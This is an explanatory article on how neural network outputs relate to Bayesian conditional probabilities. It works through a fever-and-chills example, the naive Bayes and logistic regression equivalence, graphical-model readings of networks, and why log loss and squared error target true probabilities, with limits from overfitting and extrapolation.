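# Neural network outputs and Bayesian probability over many variables

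## Conditional probability over many propositions, and what a network outputs

In Bayesian probability, a reasoner expresses uncertainty by giving each proposition a probability between 0 and 1, and revises it using Bayes' rule when evidence comes in. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Many networks produce outputs that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. People commonly read these as probabilities too, such as the probability of a disease given some symptoms or of the next word given the words so far.

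Researchers have long asked whether a network's outputs agree with conditional probabilities. Xie (2024), in *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network trained on classification?*, points to papers on this question from the early 1990s and illustrates the problem with a coin. A probability of 1/2 for heads means that about half of many flips will land heads, but it is less clear what an output of 1/2 for "dog" means for one particular photograph.

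### The joint table

A variable is a quantity that can take several values, and a proposition is a variable with just two, true and false. Take three propositions about a patient: that she is ill, that she has a fever, and that she has chills. Suppose that 10% of patients are ill, and that fever appears in 80% of the ill and 10% of the well. Suppose the same rates for chills. Suppose finally that the two symptoms are conditionally independent given the illness, which means that among the ill a fever makes chills neither more nor less likely, and likewise among the well. The probability of any combination is then a simple product. For an ill patient with both symptoms it is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, and the other seven combinations work the same way:

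| | Fever and chills | Fever only | Chills only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.064 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Well | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.729 |

These eight numbers are the joint distribution, a probability for every combination of values of all the variables. They sum to 1 and determine every probability involving the three propositions. A conditional probability, written P(A | B, C), is the probability of A given B and C. P(ill | fever, chills) is the share of the column with both symptoms that belongs to the ill, which is 0.064/(0.064 + 0.009) = 0.064/0.073, or about 0.88. If the doctor has found a fever but hasn't checked for chills, she adds the first two columns and gets 0.080/0.170, about 0.47. If she has checked and found no chills, the probability is 0.016/0.097, about 0.16.

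The product behind the table is a case of the chain rule, which holds for any variables, in any order:

P(A, B, C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B)

Independence only reduces how many probabilities we need to specify the distribution. Because fever gives no further information about chills once we know whether the person is ill, P(chills | ill, fever) simplifies to P(chills | ill). Lan and Herndon (2019) show in *Bayesian Networks* that five numbers specify the whole distribution for three propositions with this structure, whereas a general joint table needs seven, since its eight entries must sum to 1.

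Bayes' rule gives the same 0.88 without the table. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability p divided by 1 − p. As Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Representations of Conditional Probabilities*, write it, the odds after the evidence are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

odds(ill | evidence) = [P(ill) / P(well)] × [P(evidence | ill) / P(evidence | well)]

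The prior odds are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Each symptom has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and independence lets us multiply the prior odds by both ratios, so the posterior odds are 64 to 9 and the posterior probability is 64/73. Natural logarithms turn the product into a sum, −2.20 + 2.08 + 2.08 = 1.96. Adding up evidence as though every piece were independent given the hypothesis is called naive Bayes.

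### Why the table fails

A joint probability table for n propositions needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is 1,023 for ten propositions and 1,048,575 for twenty. Lan and Herndon see no hope of storing such a table for more than about thirty.

Storing the probabilities is arguably less of a problem than estimating them. In *Modeling High-Dimensional Discrete Data with Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, Bengio and Bengio had 2,000 DNA records to learn from, each with 180 yes-or-no features, which allow about 10⁵⁴ combinations. Counting gives a probability of zero to every combination that is absent from the 2,000 records, which is nearly all of them. Giving every unseen combination the same small probability is hardly better, because a new record that closely resembles hundreds of known ones is then rated no more likely than one that resembles none of them.

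The problem is worse for language. Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent's *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* puts the number of free parameters for ten consecutive words at 10⁵⁰ − 1, given a vocabulary of 100,000. The journal version (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) adds that a word sequence used to test a model will probably differ from every sequence in the training text. Its frequency in that text is therefore often zero.

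A function with fewer adjustable numbers can replace the table. Poole and Mackworth give the example of a table for P(D | A, B, C), with a probability of D for each of the eight settings of A, B and C. The table has only four different values, because B matters only when A is true and C only when A is false. A decision tree with four leaves can therefore replace the eight entries without loss, but somebody has to know or discover that structure first. A neural network assumes a much less specific structure, and its parameters are fitted to the data. Bengio and Bengio used one network for all the factors of the chain rule. For a given hidden layer size, its number of parameters grows with the square of the number of variables, while the table doubles in size with each new variable.

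A function with fewer parameters than the table has entries cannot reproduce every possible table. It also returns values for combinations that nobody has observed. These values are extrapolations, and nothing described so far guarantees that a Bayesian would reach the same ones.

### What a network computes

A neural network is built from units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. For the patient, the inputs might be 1 or 0 for fever and 1 or 0 for chills. The name "neural" comes from a loose analogy with nerve cells; Zettlemoyer, in *NN review and Neural LMs*, captions the diagram of a unit "this is not in your brain". A layer is a group of units that take the same inputs, and hidden units are those that pass their results to other units instead of straight to the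 output. The last layer produces a raw score, also called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative.

To get a probability for a single proposition, the network passes its raw score z through the sigmoid:

sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The network ends in a sigmoid because any conditional probability is the sigmoid of its log odds, as Poole and Mackworth show algebraically. In the illness example, the log odds were 1.96, and sigmoid(1.96) is 0.88. Applying a sigmoid to the network's raw score therefore treats that score as a log odds. Poole and Mackworth describe such a network as logistic regression (a sigmoid applied to a weighted sum of features) with learned features.

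When there are more than two possible answers, the softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2025), *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, the scores 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. A language model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary and uses the softmax to give each word a probability of coming next.

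Even an untrained network with random weights produces numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, so this form is no evidence that the outputs are correct or that they represent probabilities of anything in the world. If they do represent such probabilities, it is because of training.

The usual measure of error when training a network for classification is log loss, also called cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a program gives a film review a 0.70 chance of being favourable. If the review is favourable, the loss is 0.36. If it is hostile, the loss is 1.2, because the program gave that outcome a probability of only 0.30. If something happens that was given a probability of zero, the loss is infinite. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over all the examples small.

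Training uses gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single sigmoid unit, Jurafsky and Martin give the slope for each weight as the output minus the truth (1 or 0), times that weight's input. Suppose both weights and the bias start at zero, so that the output is 0.5 for every patient, and the first patient has both symptoms and is ill. The slope is then −0.5 for both weights and the bias. With a step size of 0.1, each rises to 0.05, so the raw score for such a patient becomes 0.15 and the output rises to about 0.54. Training repeats this step thousands of times, over patients of every kind.

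With one unit, the loss has a single lowest point, and training will find it. Jurafsky and Martin warn that with hidden layers, training can get stuck where the loss is higher. This matters because the main theoretical result about log loss, a proof that its minimum lies at the true conditional probabilities, applies only to the lowest point, which training may not reach.

The amount of data also matters. Bengio and Bengio measured log loss on records kept out of training. On the DNA records, a fully connected network scored 120.0, worse than the 100.4 of the crudest alternative, a model that treats all features as independent and multiplies their probabilities. After they removed the connections between features that showed little statistical dependence on each other, the network scored 82.9, better than every other model they tried. On a set of mushroom descriptions, with 22 features and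 about 4,000 training records, the fully connected network scored better than the independent model without having any connections removed, 33.6 to 47.0.

### Five quantities that share a name

In discussions of networks, several different numbers can be called "the probability", and a claim that is true of one may be false of another. An example with a second doctor helps to separate them. She knows the illness but is unsure how often it causes a fever. She gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that 80% of ill people have a fever and that 40% do. She then sees three ill patients, all with a fever.

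The conditional frequency in her data is three out of three, or 100%. Her posterior, the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence, is 8/9 for the 80% hypothesis, since three fevers in a row have probability 0.512 under it and 0.064 under the 40% hypothesis. Her probability that the next ill patient will have a fever is the posterior predictive, the average of the fever probabilities under the two hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors. This is 8/9 × 0.8 + 1/9 × 0.4, or about 0.76. The frequency and the posterior predictive are far apart after three patients, but they converge as patients accumulate, provided one of her hypotheses is right. The output of a network trained only to minimise log loss on these three records would move towards 100%.

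A posterior over weights has the same structure as the doctor's posterior over her two hypotheses, except that each hypothesis is a complete setting of the network's weights. Ordinary training returns one setting without giving a probability for each of the others, so anyone who wants the posterior has to compute or approximate it separately.

The last of the five, the stated probability, exists only for language models. It is the probability a model writes in reply to a question, such as "about 70%". It differs from the token probability, which the network gives to the next word or word piece. The token probability of the characters "70%" might be 0.9 or 0.2, but neither number is the model's probability for the proposition in question.

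| Quantity | What would make it Bayesian |
|---|---|
| Conditional frequency in the data | Frequencies counted from one set of complete records satisfy Bayes' rule automatically |
| Network output | It equals the conditional probability that follows by Bayes' rule from the distribution behind the data |
| Posterior predictive | It is Bayesian by definition; the open matter is whether a given network's output equals it |
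| Posterior over weights | Training would have to arrive at each setting of the weights as often as prior times likelihood requires |
| Stated probability | The written figure changes with new evidence by the amount that Bayes' rule requires |

### Three tests

The most direct test compares a network's outputs with a known posterior. A researcher writes the process that generates the data, works out the exact answer by Bayes' rule, and trains a network on samples alone. Xie did this with a single number x drawn from one of two equally likely bell curves, centred on 0 and 3 and equally wide. The exact log odds for the second curve are 3x − 4.5. After 100 training updates, the network's outputs almost matched the exact answer. When Xie doubled the width of the first bell curve, the outputs still differed clearly from the exact answer after 10,000 updates, mostly at high values of x, where few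 samples fall. The test requires a known generating process, which nobody has for photographs or English prose.

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability, which can be checked without knowing the truth. For example, the probabilities of "ill" and "well" must sum to 1, and "ill with a fever" cannot be more probable than "fever". Softmax makes the probabilities within a single output sum to 1, but it does not guarantee coherence across separate questions. There, P(ill | fever) × P(fever) must equal P(fever | ill) × P(ill). In the illness example, both products are 0.08.

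A network is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the cases to which it assigns 70% should turn out to be true. Checking this requires a record of outcomes and enough cases at each probability level to estimate the frequency.

A network that matched the exact posterior on every question would also be coherent, and calibrated on cases from the same source. But a network can be coherent and calibrated without matching the posterior. For example, a network that gives every patient a 10% chance of being ill, whatever the symptoms, is coherent, and it is perfectly calibrated because 10% of patients are ill. Yet its answer for a patient with fever and chills is 78 percentage points too low. Coherence also does not guarantee calibration. A doctor who applies Bayes' rule correctly but starts from a prior of 0.5 will give patients with both symptoms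 a 98% chance of being ill, when 88% of them are.

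## A single network unit as naive Bayes, and what hidden layers add

With the right weights, a single sigmoid unit performs exactly the naive Bayes calculation, and the algebra that proves this also gives the weights.

### The identity

Let H be a hypothesis and x₁, …, xₙ pieces of evidence, each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. Write pᵢ for the probability that evidence i is present when H is true, and qᵢ for the probability that it is present when H is false. If the pieces are conditionally independent given H, Bayes' rule becomes a sum, in the log-odds form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, sets out:

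log odds(H | x₁, …, xₙ) = ln[P(H) / P(not H)] + one term for each piece of evidence

The term for evidence i is ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) if the evidence is present. If it is absent, the term is ln[(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)], because the absence of a symptom is evidence too. Since xᵢ is either 1 or 0, one expression covers both cases:

xᵢ × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + (1 − xᵢ) × ln[(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)]

Now collect everything that multiplies xᵢ into a weight wᵢ, and put the rest into a constant b:

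wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − ln[(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)]

b = ln[P(H) / P(not H)] + the sum over all i of ln[(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)]

The log odds are then b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, which is the raw score of a single sigmoid unit.

In the illness example, fever and chills each have p = 0.8 and q = 0.1. Each weight is therefore ln 8 − ln(2/9), about 3.58, and the bias is ln(1/9) + 2 ln(2/9), about −5.21. The unit reproduces every column of the joint table:

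| Symptoms present | Raw score | Odds of illness | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.96 | 64 to 9 | 0.88 |
| One | −1.62 | 16 to 81 | 0.16 |
| Neither | −5.21 | 4 to 729 | 0.005 |

Statisticians know this as the equivalence of naive Bayes and logistic regression, which the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Learning* states on the condition that every feature is observed. If the doctor hasn't checked for chills, naive Bayes leaves out the chills term and gives 0.47. The unit above can't leave out an input. An input of 0 means "no chills", and the output would be 0.16. One remedy is to give each symptom two inputs, one for "present" with weight ln 8 and one for "absent" with weight ln(2/9), and to use the prior log odds of −2.20 as the bias. Both inputs are then 0 for an unchecked symptom, and the unit also gives 0.47. With this coding each weight is a log likelihood ratio, whereas with one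 input per symptom it is the difference between two of them.

Many readers outside statistics learned of the equivalence from Yudkowsky's *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* (2008), one of a series of essays about words and categories. He imagines five traits, such as speaking a language, wearing clothes and having red blood. Each trait is evidence about the others, but they become roughly independent once we know whether the thing is human. A central "human" unit connected to all five can therefore combine the evidence from the known traits to predict the rest. If that unit applies a sigmoid and the weights match the log likelihood ratios, Yudkowsky writes, the network is "exactly, mathematically equivalent to Naive Bayes".

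The derivation above confirms this for the step in which evidence flows into the central unit. Yudkowsky adds, as "a good guess", that the equivalence is one of the reasons sigmoid units often work so well, and offers no experiment to support it. The guess is plausible where the evidence is close to independent, since a unit then needs only the right weights to be exactly correct. But many networks now use other functions in their hidden units and work well, so the equivalence can hardly be the general explanation.

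The equivalence is also less informative than it looks, because it holds for any weights. Even a unit with random weights performs exact naive Bayes for some imaginary population. One such population has qᵢ = 0.5 and pᵢ = sigmoid(wᵢ) for each input, with the prior chosen to match the unit's bias. Whether the unit's output is the right probability for real patients depends on whether the imaginary population resembles the real one.

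### Evidence counted twice

Suppose that chills repeat fever, so that every patient has both symptoms or neither, with the rates for fever as before. Chills then add no information once fever is known, and the right probability for a patient with both is 8/17, about 0.47. Naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. For a patient with both symptoms, it multiplies the odds by 8 for the fever and by 8 again for the chills, and still gives 0.88. For a patient with neither, it gives 0.5%, when the right answer is 2/83, about 2.4%.

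A single unit makes this mistake if its weights are computed one symptom at a time from the formula above. Training on log loss can avoid this mistake because it adjusts the weights together. For patients with neither symptom, the raw score is the bias, so the bias should be ln(2/81), about −3.70. For patients with both, the raw score should be ln(8/9), about −0.12. The two weights must therefore add up to 3.58, and any two numbers with that sum will work.

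Gradient descent starting from zero gives weights of 1.79 and 1.79, because the two inputs are always equal here and both weights therefore get the same update at each step. From a different start the result might be 3.58 and 0, or 5.00 and −1.42. All of these give the same output for every patient in this population. Someone who saw the weights 5.00 and −1.42 might conclude that chills are evidence against the illness, although a patient with chills is just as likely to be ill as a patient with fever. A learned weight depends on the unit's other inputs, and sometimes on where training started, so it is not in general the log likelihood ratio of the proposition it multiplies.

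These units give different outputs for patients who never occur in the data. For a patient with a fever and no chills, weights of 1.79 and 1.79 give 0.13, weights of 3.58 and 0 give 0.47, and weights of 5.00 and −1.42 give 0.79. If chills stopped following fever one winter, the choice between these outputs would matter, and we could not make it from the old records.

Double counting can also come from a network's wiring. Yudkowsky's *Neural Categories* (2008), an earlier essay in the same series, describes a factory that sorts objects into "bleggs" and "rubes". A typical blegg is blue, egg-shaped and furred, glows in the dark and contains vanadium, while a typical rube is a smooth red cube that contains palladium and doesn't glow. One network in the essay connects every feature directly to every other. Activating "glows" raises "contains vanadium", which raises "glows" again, so the network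 counts the same evidence again. A network with a central unit for the category avoids this by passing evidence in once and then out once. It also needs fewer connections, because their number grows in proportion to the number of features instead of its square.

### A pattern that one unit cannot represent

Adjusting the weights works for repeated evidence because the log odds can still be written as a weighted sum. There is a simple test for whether this is possible with two inputs B and C. Add the raw score for "both true" to the raw score for "neither true". In a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, the total is

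(b + w₁ + w₂) + b = 2b + w₁ + w₂

The raw scores for "only B" and "only C" have the same total, (b + w₁) + (b + w₂), for every choice of weights.

Suppose that A has a probability above 0.5 if exactly one of B and C is true, and below 0.5 otherwise. The raw score is positive when the probability is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. The scores for "only B" and "only C" must therefore have a positive total, and the scores for "both" and "neither" must have a negative total. But the two totals are equal for any single unit, so no single unit can represent this pattern, even with more data or longer training.

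Suppose B and C are independent and each true half the time, and A has probability 0.9 when exactly one of them is true and 0.1 otherwise. The single unit with the lowest log loss has zero weights and zero bias, so it outputs 0.5 in every case, as does naive Bayes. A is true in half of the cases with B and half of the cases without B, so B alone is no evidence about A, and neither is C alone. Knowing both, however, is enough to predict A correctly 90% of the time. The factory example has the same pattern, which *Neural Categories* describes as hard to represent "without extra nodes". Sea-blue colour and a round shape each strongly indicate vanadium when found alone, but together they always indicate palladium.

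Two extra nodes are enough. Let the hidden units be

h₁ = sigmoid(20B + 20C − 10)

h₂ = sigmoid(20B + 20C − 30)

The weights are large, so each output is very close to 0 or 1. The unit h₁ is on when at least one of B and C is true, and h₂ is on only when both are. The output unit then takes h₁ as evidence for A and h₂ as evidence against it, with a raw score of −2.20 + 4.39h₁ − 4.39h₂:

| Case | h₁ | h₂ | Raw score | Output |
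|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither true | 0 | 0 | −2.20 | 0.1 |
| Exactly one true | 1 | 0 | 2.20 | 0.9 |
| Both true | 1 | 1 | −2.20 | 0.1 |

These weights were easy to choose by hand, but training can also find hidden units for the same pattern. An early version of *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Li, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports training networks with thirty hidden units on it. Ordinary gradient descent reached 100% accuracy in both set-ups, after 1,693 passes through the data in one and 4,000 in the other. Accuracy measures only whether the yes-or-no answers are right, so the result shows that training found the pattern but not that the outputs were good probabilities.

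The hidden units in the table can naturally be named "at least one" and "both", but another pair works equally well. If h₁ stands for "B without C" and h₂ for "C without B", and both have a weight of 4.39 at the output, the network gives the same probabilities in all four cases. So knowing a network's output for every input does not determine what its hidden units stand for. The output unit in the table is also not a naive Bayes calculation for the real distribution of its inputs. "Both" can't be true unless "at least one" is, so the two are far from independent given A, and the weights of 4.39 and −4.39 give the right probabilities only when used together.

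The construction extends to any number of inputs. For each combination of n true-or-false inputs, a designer can add one hidden unit that is on for that combination alone, and set its output weight to give the log odds that combination requires. The network can then match any conditional probability table as closely as one likes, provided that no entry is exactly 0 or 1. But it needs 2ⁿ hidden units, which is the size of the table it was meant to replace, whereas the exactly-one network needed two. Hidden units save space only when a moderate number of them, reused across many combinations, can capture the dependence in the data.

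### Can a whole network be read as a graphical model?

If one unit can be read as a small piece of Bayesian reasoning, a whole network might be read the same way, with each hidden unit as the probability of some hidden proposition. Several researchers have made this idea precise using probabilistic graphical models. A probabilistic graphical model is a joint distribution written as a graph with one node for each variable. In a Bayesian network, also called a belief network, arrows connect the nodes and never form a cycle. Each node has a rule for its probability given the nodes that point to it, and the joint probability of a full set of values is the product of these conditional probabilities, as in the chain rule.

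Neal (1992), in *Connectionist learning of belief networks*, built such a model out of sigmoid units. Each unit in his sigmoid belief network is a random variable that is either on or off. The units are ordered, and the probability that a unit is on, given the values of the earlier ones, is the sigmoid of a weighted sum of those values. The product of these probabilities is a joint distribution over all the units, so the network assigns a probability to any variable given any others. Neal shows that with hidden units, such networks can represent any distribution over the visible ones.

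Computing the conditional probabilities is harder. Exact methods either work only for special kinds of graph or take exponential time in the worst case. Neal saw Gibbs sampling as the only plausible method for densely connected networks. It holds the known units at their values and visits the others in turn, drawing a new value for each from its distribution given the current state of all the rest. After long enough, the fraction of time a unit is on approximates its conditional probability of being on, though it is hard to know how long is enough. If the known units all come first in the order, a single pass from front to back is enough to produce a valid random sample, and repeated passes estimate the probability.

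An ordinary network with the same weights also makes one pass from front to back, but it doesn't draw random values. It passes on the probabilities themselves, and this changes the answer. Consider a patient with a fever whose chills the doctor wants to predict. One hidden unit represents the illness, with a probability of 8/17 given the fever. The next unit represents chills, with a bias of −2.20 and a weight of 3.58 on illness, so that it outputs 0.8 for the ill and 0.1 for the well. In Neal's network the illness unit is on in 8 passes out of 17, and the probability of chills is

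8/17 × 0.8 + 9/17 × 0.1 = 0.43

This agrees with the joint table. The ordinary network multiplies the weight of 3.58 by 0.47, as though the patient were 47% ill, and gets a raw score of −0.51 and an output of 0.375. The two networks have the same graph and weights, but their outputs differ because the sigmoid is curved, so applying it to an average input doesn't give the average of its outputs. Yudkowsky's central unit has the same problem if it sends its value through sigmoid units to predict the missing traits.

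Given this mismatch, Li and colleagues look for a different graphical model that the ordinary network does match. They first copy every hidden unit that feeds several later ones, together with everything that leads up to it, until the graph is a tree. Then they replace each unit below the output with L copies, again with everything that leads up to it, and divide the weight on each copy's connection by L. In the chills example with L = 2, two independent "ill" variables each carry a weight of 1.79. Both are on with probability 0.22, only one with probability 0.50, and neither with probability 0.28. The probability of chills is 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 in these three cases, which averages to about 0.40, already closer to the ordinary network's 0.375. As L grows, the share of copies that are on approaches 8/17 and its random variation disappears.

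They prove that in the limit as L goes to infinity, the probability of every node given the inputs equals the output of the corresponding unit in the neural network. They also prove that the derivative of the log likelihood with respect to each weight is the same as the derivative of the network's log loss. They call this graphical model the right one because ordinary training is consistent with it, but not with the simpler model in which each unit is a single random variable.

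Both theorems are exact for networks of sigmoid units with any arrangement of layers. For rectified linear units, which output their raw score if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the paper only sketches an extension. The infinite model is meant to give the numbers inside a network a precise meaning, not to be built. The meaning is odd, because the patient in the chills example no longer has one illness that is present or absent, but infinitely many independent copies of it, each with a negligible effect. Because the theorem covers every setting of the weights, including random ones, it cannot show that a network's probabilities are the right ones for the world, any more than the imaginary population could for a single unit.

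In March 2026, the Hacker News post *Transformers Are Bayesian Networks* (Anon84, 2026) linked to a preprint that makes a wider claim about transformers, the architecture of today's large language models. A transformer alternates between attention, in which each position in the text gathers information from other positions, and small feed-forward networks, which process the result at each position. The preprint's main theorem is that any transformer with sigmoid units, whatever its weights, carries out belief propagation, an algorithm that repeatedly updates the probabilities at each node of a graphical model from those of its neighbours. The graph has a node for each position in the text, and its connections come from the attention weights.

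The theorem is true mainly by definition. The preprint uses the transformer's operations to define a graph and an update rule, then notes that the two computations agree. It argues that this identification is informative because nobody designed transformers to perform belief propagation. A commenter in the Hacker News thread who had read the accompanying computer-checked proofs objected that the two sides match only because the author wrote them to match. The commenter also reported that the code includes other central claims as axioms, which a proof checker accepts without proof, including the claim that the feed-forward layer computes the Bayesian update.

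The update rule can also give wrong answers. In the exact version of the construction, a node adds the log odds of two neighbours' probabilities and applies a sigmoid. This is naive Bayes with an even prior, and it is correct when the two probabilities summarise independent evidence about the same proposition. The preprint's example combines a probability of 0.8 that Jack likes Jill with a probability of 0.4 that Jill likes Jack to judge whether they will date. The rule gives 0.73, but if a date requires both of them to be willing, its probability cannot exceed 0.4. Belief propagation is also guaranteed to be exact only on graphs without loops, because evidence can travel around a loop and return to where it started, as it did among the features of the bleggs.

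The preprint's second, more substantial result gives explicit weights with which a transformer runs belief propagation on a graph of named nodes that somebody has specified in advance. *The Quantified Boolean Bayesian Network* (Coppola, 2024) describes this kind of network. Each node is a complete statement about particular individuals, such as "Jack likes Jill", and rules written by hand connect the statements. A general language model is not given such a list of statements. Training adjusts its weights to predict text, and Neal had already warned that the units in his far smaller networks need not represent propositions "meaningful in human terms".

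## What training is proved to aim at: the conditional probabilities of the training data

If training reaches the lowest possible average log loss, a network's outputs equal the conditional probabilities in the process that produced the training data. The proof takes a few lines and assumes nothing about what individual units do, so the result holds even if the hidden units don't stand for any recognisable proposition.

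### The proof for log loss

Let x be everything the network receives as input, such as a patient's symptoms, and let y be the answer it has to predict. Write P(y | x) for the true conditional probability in the source of the data, and q(y | x) for the network's output. Consider only the cases with one particular x. Each value of y turns up in a fraction P(y | x) of them and costs −ln q(y | x) each time. With Σ for a sum over all values of y, the average loss over these cases is

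loss at x = −Σ P(y | x) ln q(y | x)

Adding and subtracting Σ P(y | x) ln P(y | x) splits this into two terms:

loss at x = −Σ P(y | x) ln P(y | x) + Σ P(y | x) ln[P(y | x) / q(y | x)]

The first term is the entropy of y given x, which measures how unpredictable y remains once we know x. It doesn't contain q, so training cannot change it. The second term is the KL divergence, the average extra log loss from using q when the true distribution is P.

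It remains to show that the KL divergence is never negative. For every positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, and the two are equal only at t = 1. Suppose that every P(y | x) is above zero, and put t = q/P:

−KL = Σ P ln(q/P) ≤ Σ P(q/P − 1) = Σ q − Σ P = 1 − 1 = 0

The divergence is zero when q equals P for every y, and positive otherwise. The overall loss averages the loss at each x, weighted by how often that x occurs. So a network that can set its output at each x independently of its outputs at other values of x reaches the lowest overall loss by matching P(y | x) at every x that occurs.

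The training program receives only labels, 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a well one, not these probabilities. But the labels for a given x occur with frequencies P(y | x), so the average loss over labelled cases has the same expected value as the formula above. A network can therefore learn to output 0.88 from records that contain only ones and zeros.

### Squared error, and a loss that fails

Squared error, the square of the difference between the output and the label, has the same target. With two classes, let p be P(y = 1 | x) and let f be the output. The average squared error at x is

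p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = f² − 2pf + p = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on f, and the one before it is lowest, at zero, when f = p.

Absolute error, the plain distance between output and label, looks just as reasonable but has a different target. Its average is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f, which changes with f at a constant rate of 1 − 2p. If p is above 0.5, the best output is 1, however small the margin. The patients with both fever and chills, of whom 64 in 73 are ill, show the difference:

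| Output | Average log loss | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.88 (64/73) | **0.373** | **0.108** | 0.216 |
| 0.98 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.138 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.123 | **0.123** |

Statisticians call a loss proper if predicting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. Log loss and squared error are proper, but absolute error is not.

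Richard and Lippmann (1991) gave short proofs for both losses in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, the standard reference for these results. They credited the two-class result for squared error to a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart, and an earlier proof for log loss to Hampshire and Perlmutter. Richard and Lippmann's proofs treat each output separately, without constraining the outputs to sum to 1. Xie's *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network*, from the ICLR 2025 blog track, adapts the argument to softmax outputs, and the split into entropy and KL divergence above follows that version.

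If the classes overlap, so that patients with the same symptoms are sometimes ill and sometimes well, an intermediate output is correct. Richard and Lippmann were also correcting engineers at the time, who often read an output far from 0 and 1 as a sign that the network needed more training.

### What happens when an assumption fails

The proof makes four assumptions, none of which holds exactly in practice: the network can represent P(y | x), there is enough training data that the average loss on it is close to the average over the whole source, training reaches the minimum loss, and new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

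A network that is too simple to match the true probability at every input trades accuracy at some inputs for accuracy at others. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give an example with a single number x in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* Half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. A single sigmoid unit cannot produce these steps, and the one with the lowest log loss is roughly sigmoid(1.45x), which rises smoothly through the middle region. It gives 0.7 at x = 0.58, where only half of the cases are positive. With a weight of zero, the unit would output 0.5 everywhere and be perfectly calibrated, but the sloping curve has a lower loss because it is more accurate at the two ends.

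Too little data has a different effect. The training loss is lowest when the outputs match the frequencies in the records, and with enough inputs every record is unique. If a patient's identity number is one of the inputs, each patient is the only case with that x, so the frequency of illness there is either 0% or 100%. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for a single sigmoid unit with at least as many effective parameters as training examples. With that many parameters, some setting of the weights puts every training example on the correct side of 0.5. Each doubling of those weights lowers the training loss further, so gradient descent increases them without limit and the outputs approach 0 and 1, although the true probabilities are much less extreme. The paper proves that, because the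 labels are noisy, the log loss on new cases also grows without limit.

They also prove that stopping early can avoid this. If training stops at the right moment, the outputs are close to the true conditional probabilities, and they get closer with more data. The stopping point in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem shows that a good stopping point exists but not how to find it. With limited data, the network may pass close to the true probabilities and then move away from them while the training loss keeps falling.

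Training can also stop short of the minimum. One example is the earlier network for the pattern in which A is likely only if exactly one of B and C is true. If all its weights start at zero, the average slope of the loss is zero for every weight, so gradient descent never changes them and the output stays at 0.5 for all four combinations of B and C. Random starting weights avoid this problem, but in general nobody can confirm that a large network has reached its lowest possible loss.

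A network must be calibrated if no relabelling of its outputs, such as changing every 0.7 to 0.6, would lower its loss. This holds even if the loss is far above the minimum, provided that it is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability minimises it. For example, if only 60% of the cases to which a network gives 0.7 are positive, changing the output to 0.6 in all of them would lower the loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove an approximate version of this result for small, smooth relabellings, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends it to more than two classes.

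They suspect that this explains why many large networks are well calibrated. A few extra layers can apply a smooth relabelling, so a well-trained deep network should already have made any gain that one offers. A single sigmoid unit has no such layers. This explanation is only a heuristic, and it would guarantee only calibration, which even the network stuck at 0.5 has.

The remaining assumption concerns unfamiliar inputs. The overall loss weights each x by how often it occurs, so the proof places no constraint on the output for an x that never occurs, and rare inputs have little weight. Richard and Lippmann saw this in simulations with known answers, where the outputs were least accurate in regions with few samples.

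How networks behave far from their training data is therefore an empirical question, and the findings differ. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that networks of rectified linear units almost always give probabilities close to 0 or 1 there. This happens because such a network is made of linear pieces, so its raw scores eventually grow at a constant rate along a straight line away from the data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight image and text datasets with unfamiliar versions of the inputs, such as sketches of objects that the training set showed in photographs. The further these inputs were from the training data, the closer the outputs tended to come to the overall frequencies of the classes. Unfamiliar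 inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, which left the biases to determine the output. The pattern had exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network.

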